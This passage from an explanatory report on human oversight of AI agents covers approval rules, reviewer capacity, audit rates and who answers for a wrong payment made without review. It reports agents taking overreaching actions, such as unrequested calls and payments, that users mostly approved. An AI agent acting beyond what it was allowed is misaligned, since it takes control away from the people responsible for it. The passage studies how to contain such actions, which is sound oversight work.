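The people who set rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, which postponed the decision. They then approved most of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 individually. Some were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and no real money was involved, so people may be stricter at work. Still, a rule that sends every payment to a person protects the company only if that person is prepared to refuse some.

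*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending people more cases can make the system less safe. Suppose an employee at the refund desk catches 90% of errors when checking 100 payments a day, but only 30% when checking all 1,000. If the 100 most doubtful payments contain 30 of the 43 errors, the employee catches 27 errors by checking only those payments and about 13 by checking all of them. The study also found that reviewers agreed only moderately about which of 125 agent actions were risky, so the company should write down what its staff must refuse.

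### Who answers for an action that nobody saw

When the fast policy makes a wrong payment with high confidence, there may be no reviewer who can answer for it. An employee who audits 5% of actions cannot answer for the other 95%, and one who approves hundreds of payments a day may have had no real chance to notice the error. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites Green's 2022 review of 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems. Mitchell and colleagues similarly object that the burden of overseeing AI agents falls almost entirely on users, although developers and the companies that deploy agents decide what users can see and stop.

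The law and the contract with the model's provider determine who must compensate the customer. Responsibility is easier to assign inside the company, because somebody chose which steps to delegate, the confidence threshold, the spending limits and the audit rate. For each kind of action, the company should name a person who approves these settings and has the authority to switch off the fast policy. The log can then record the settings in force and the person responsible for every action the large model did not see. If the desk wrongly paid $50 at a confidence of 0.97, the person responsible for payments would have to explain why the threshold was 0.95 when the cost of a mistake required 0.9996.
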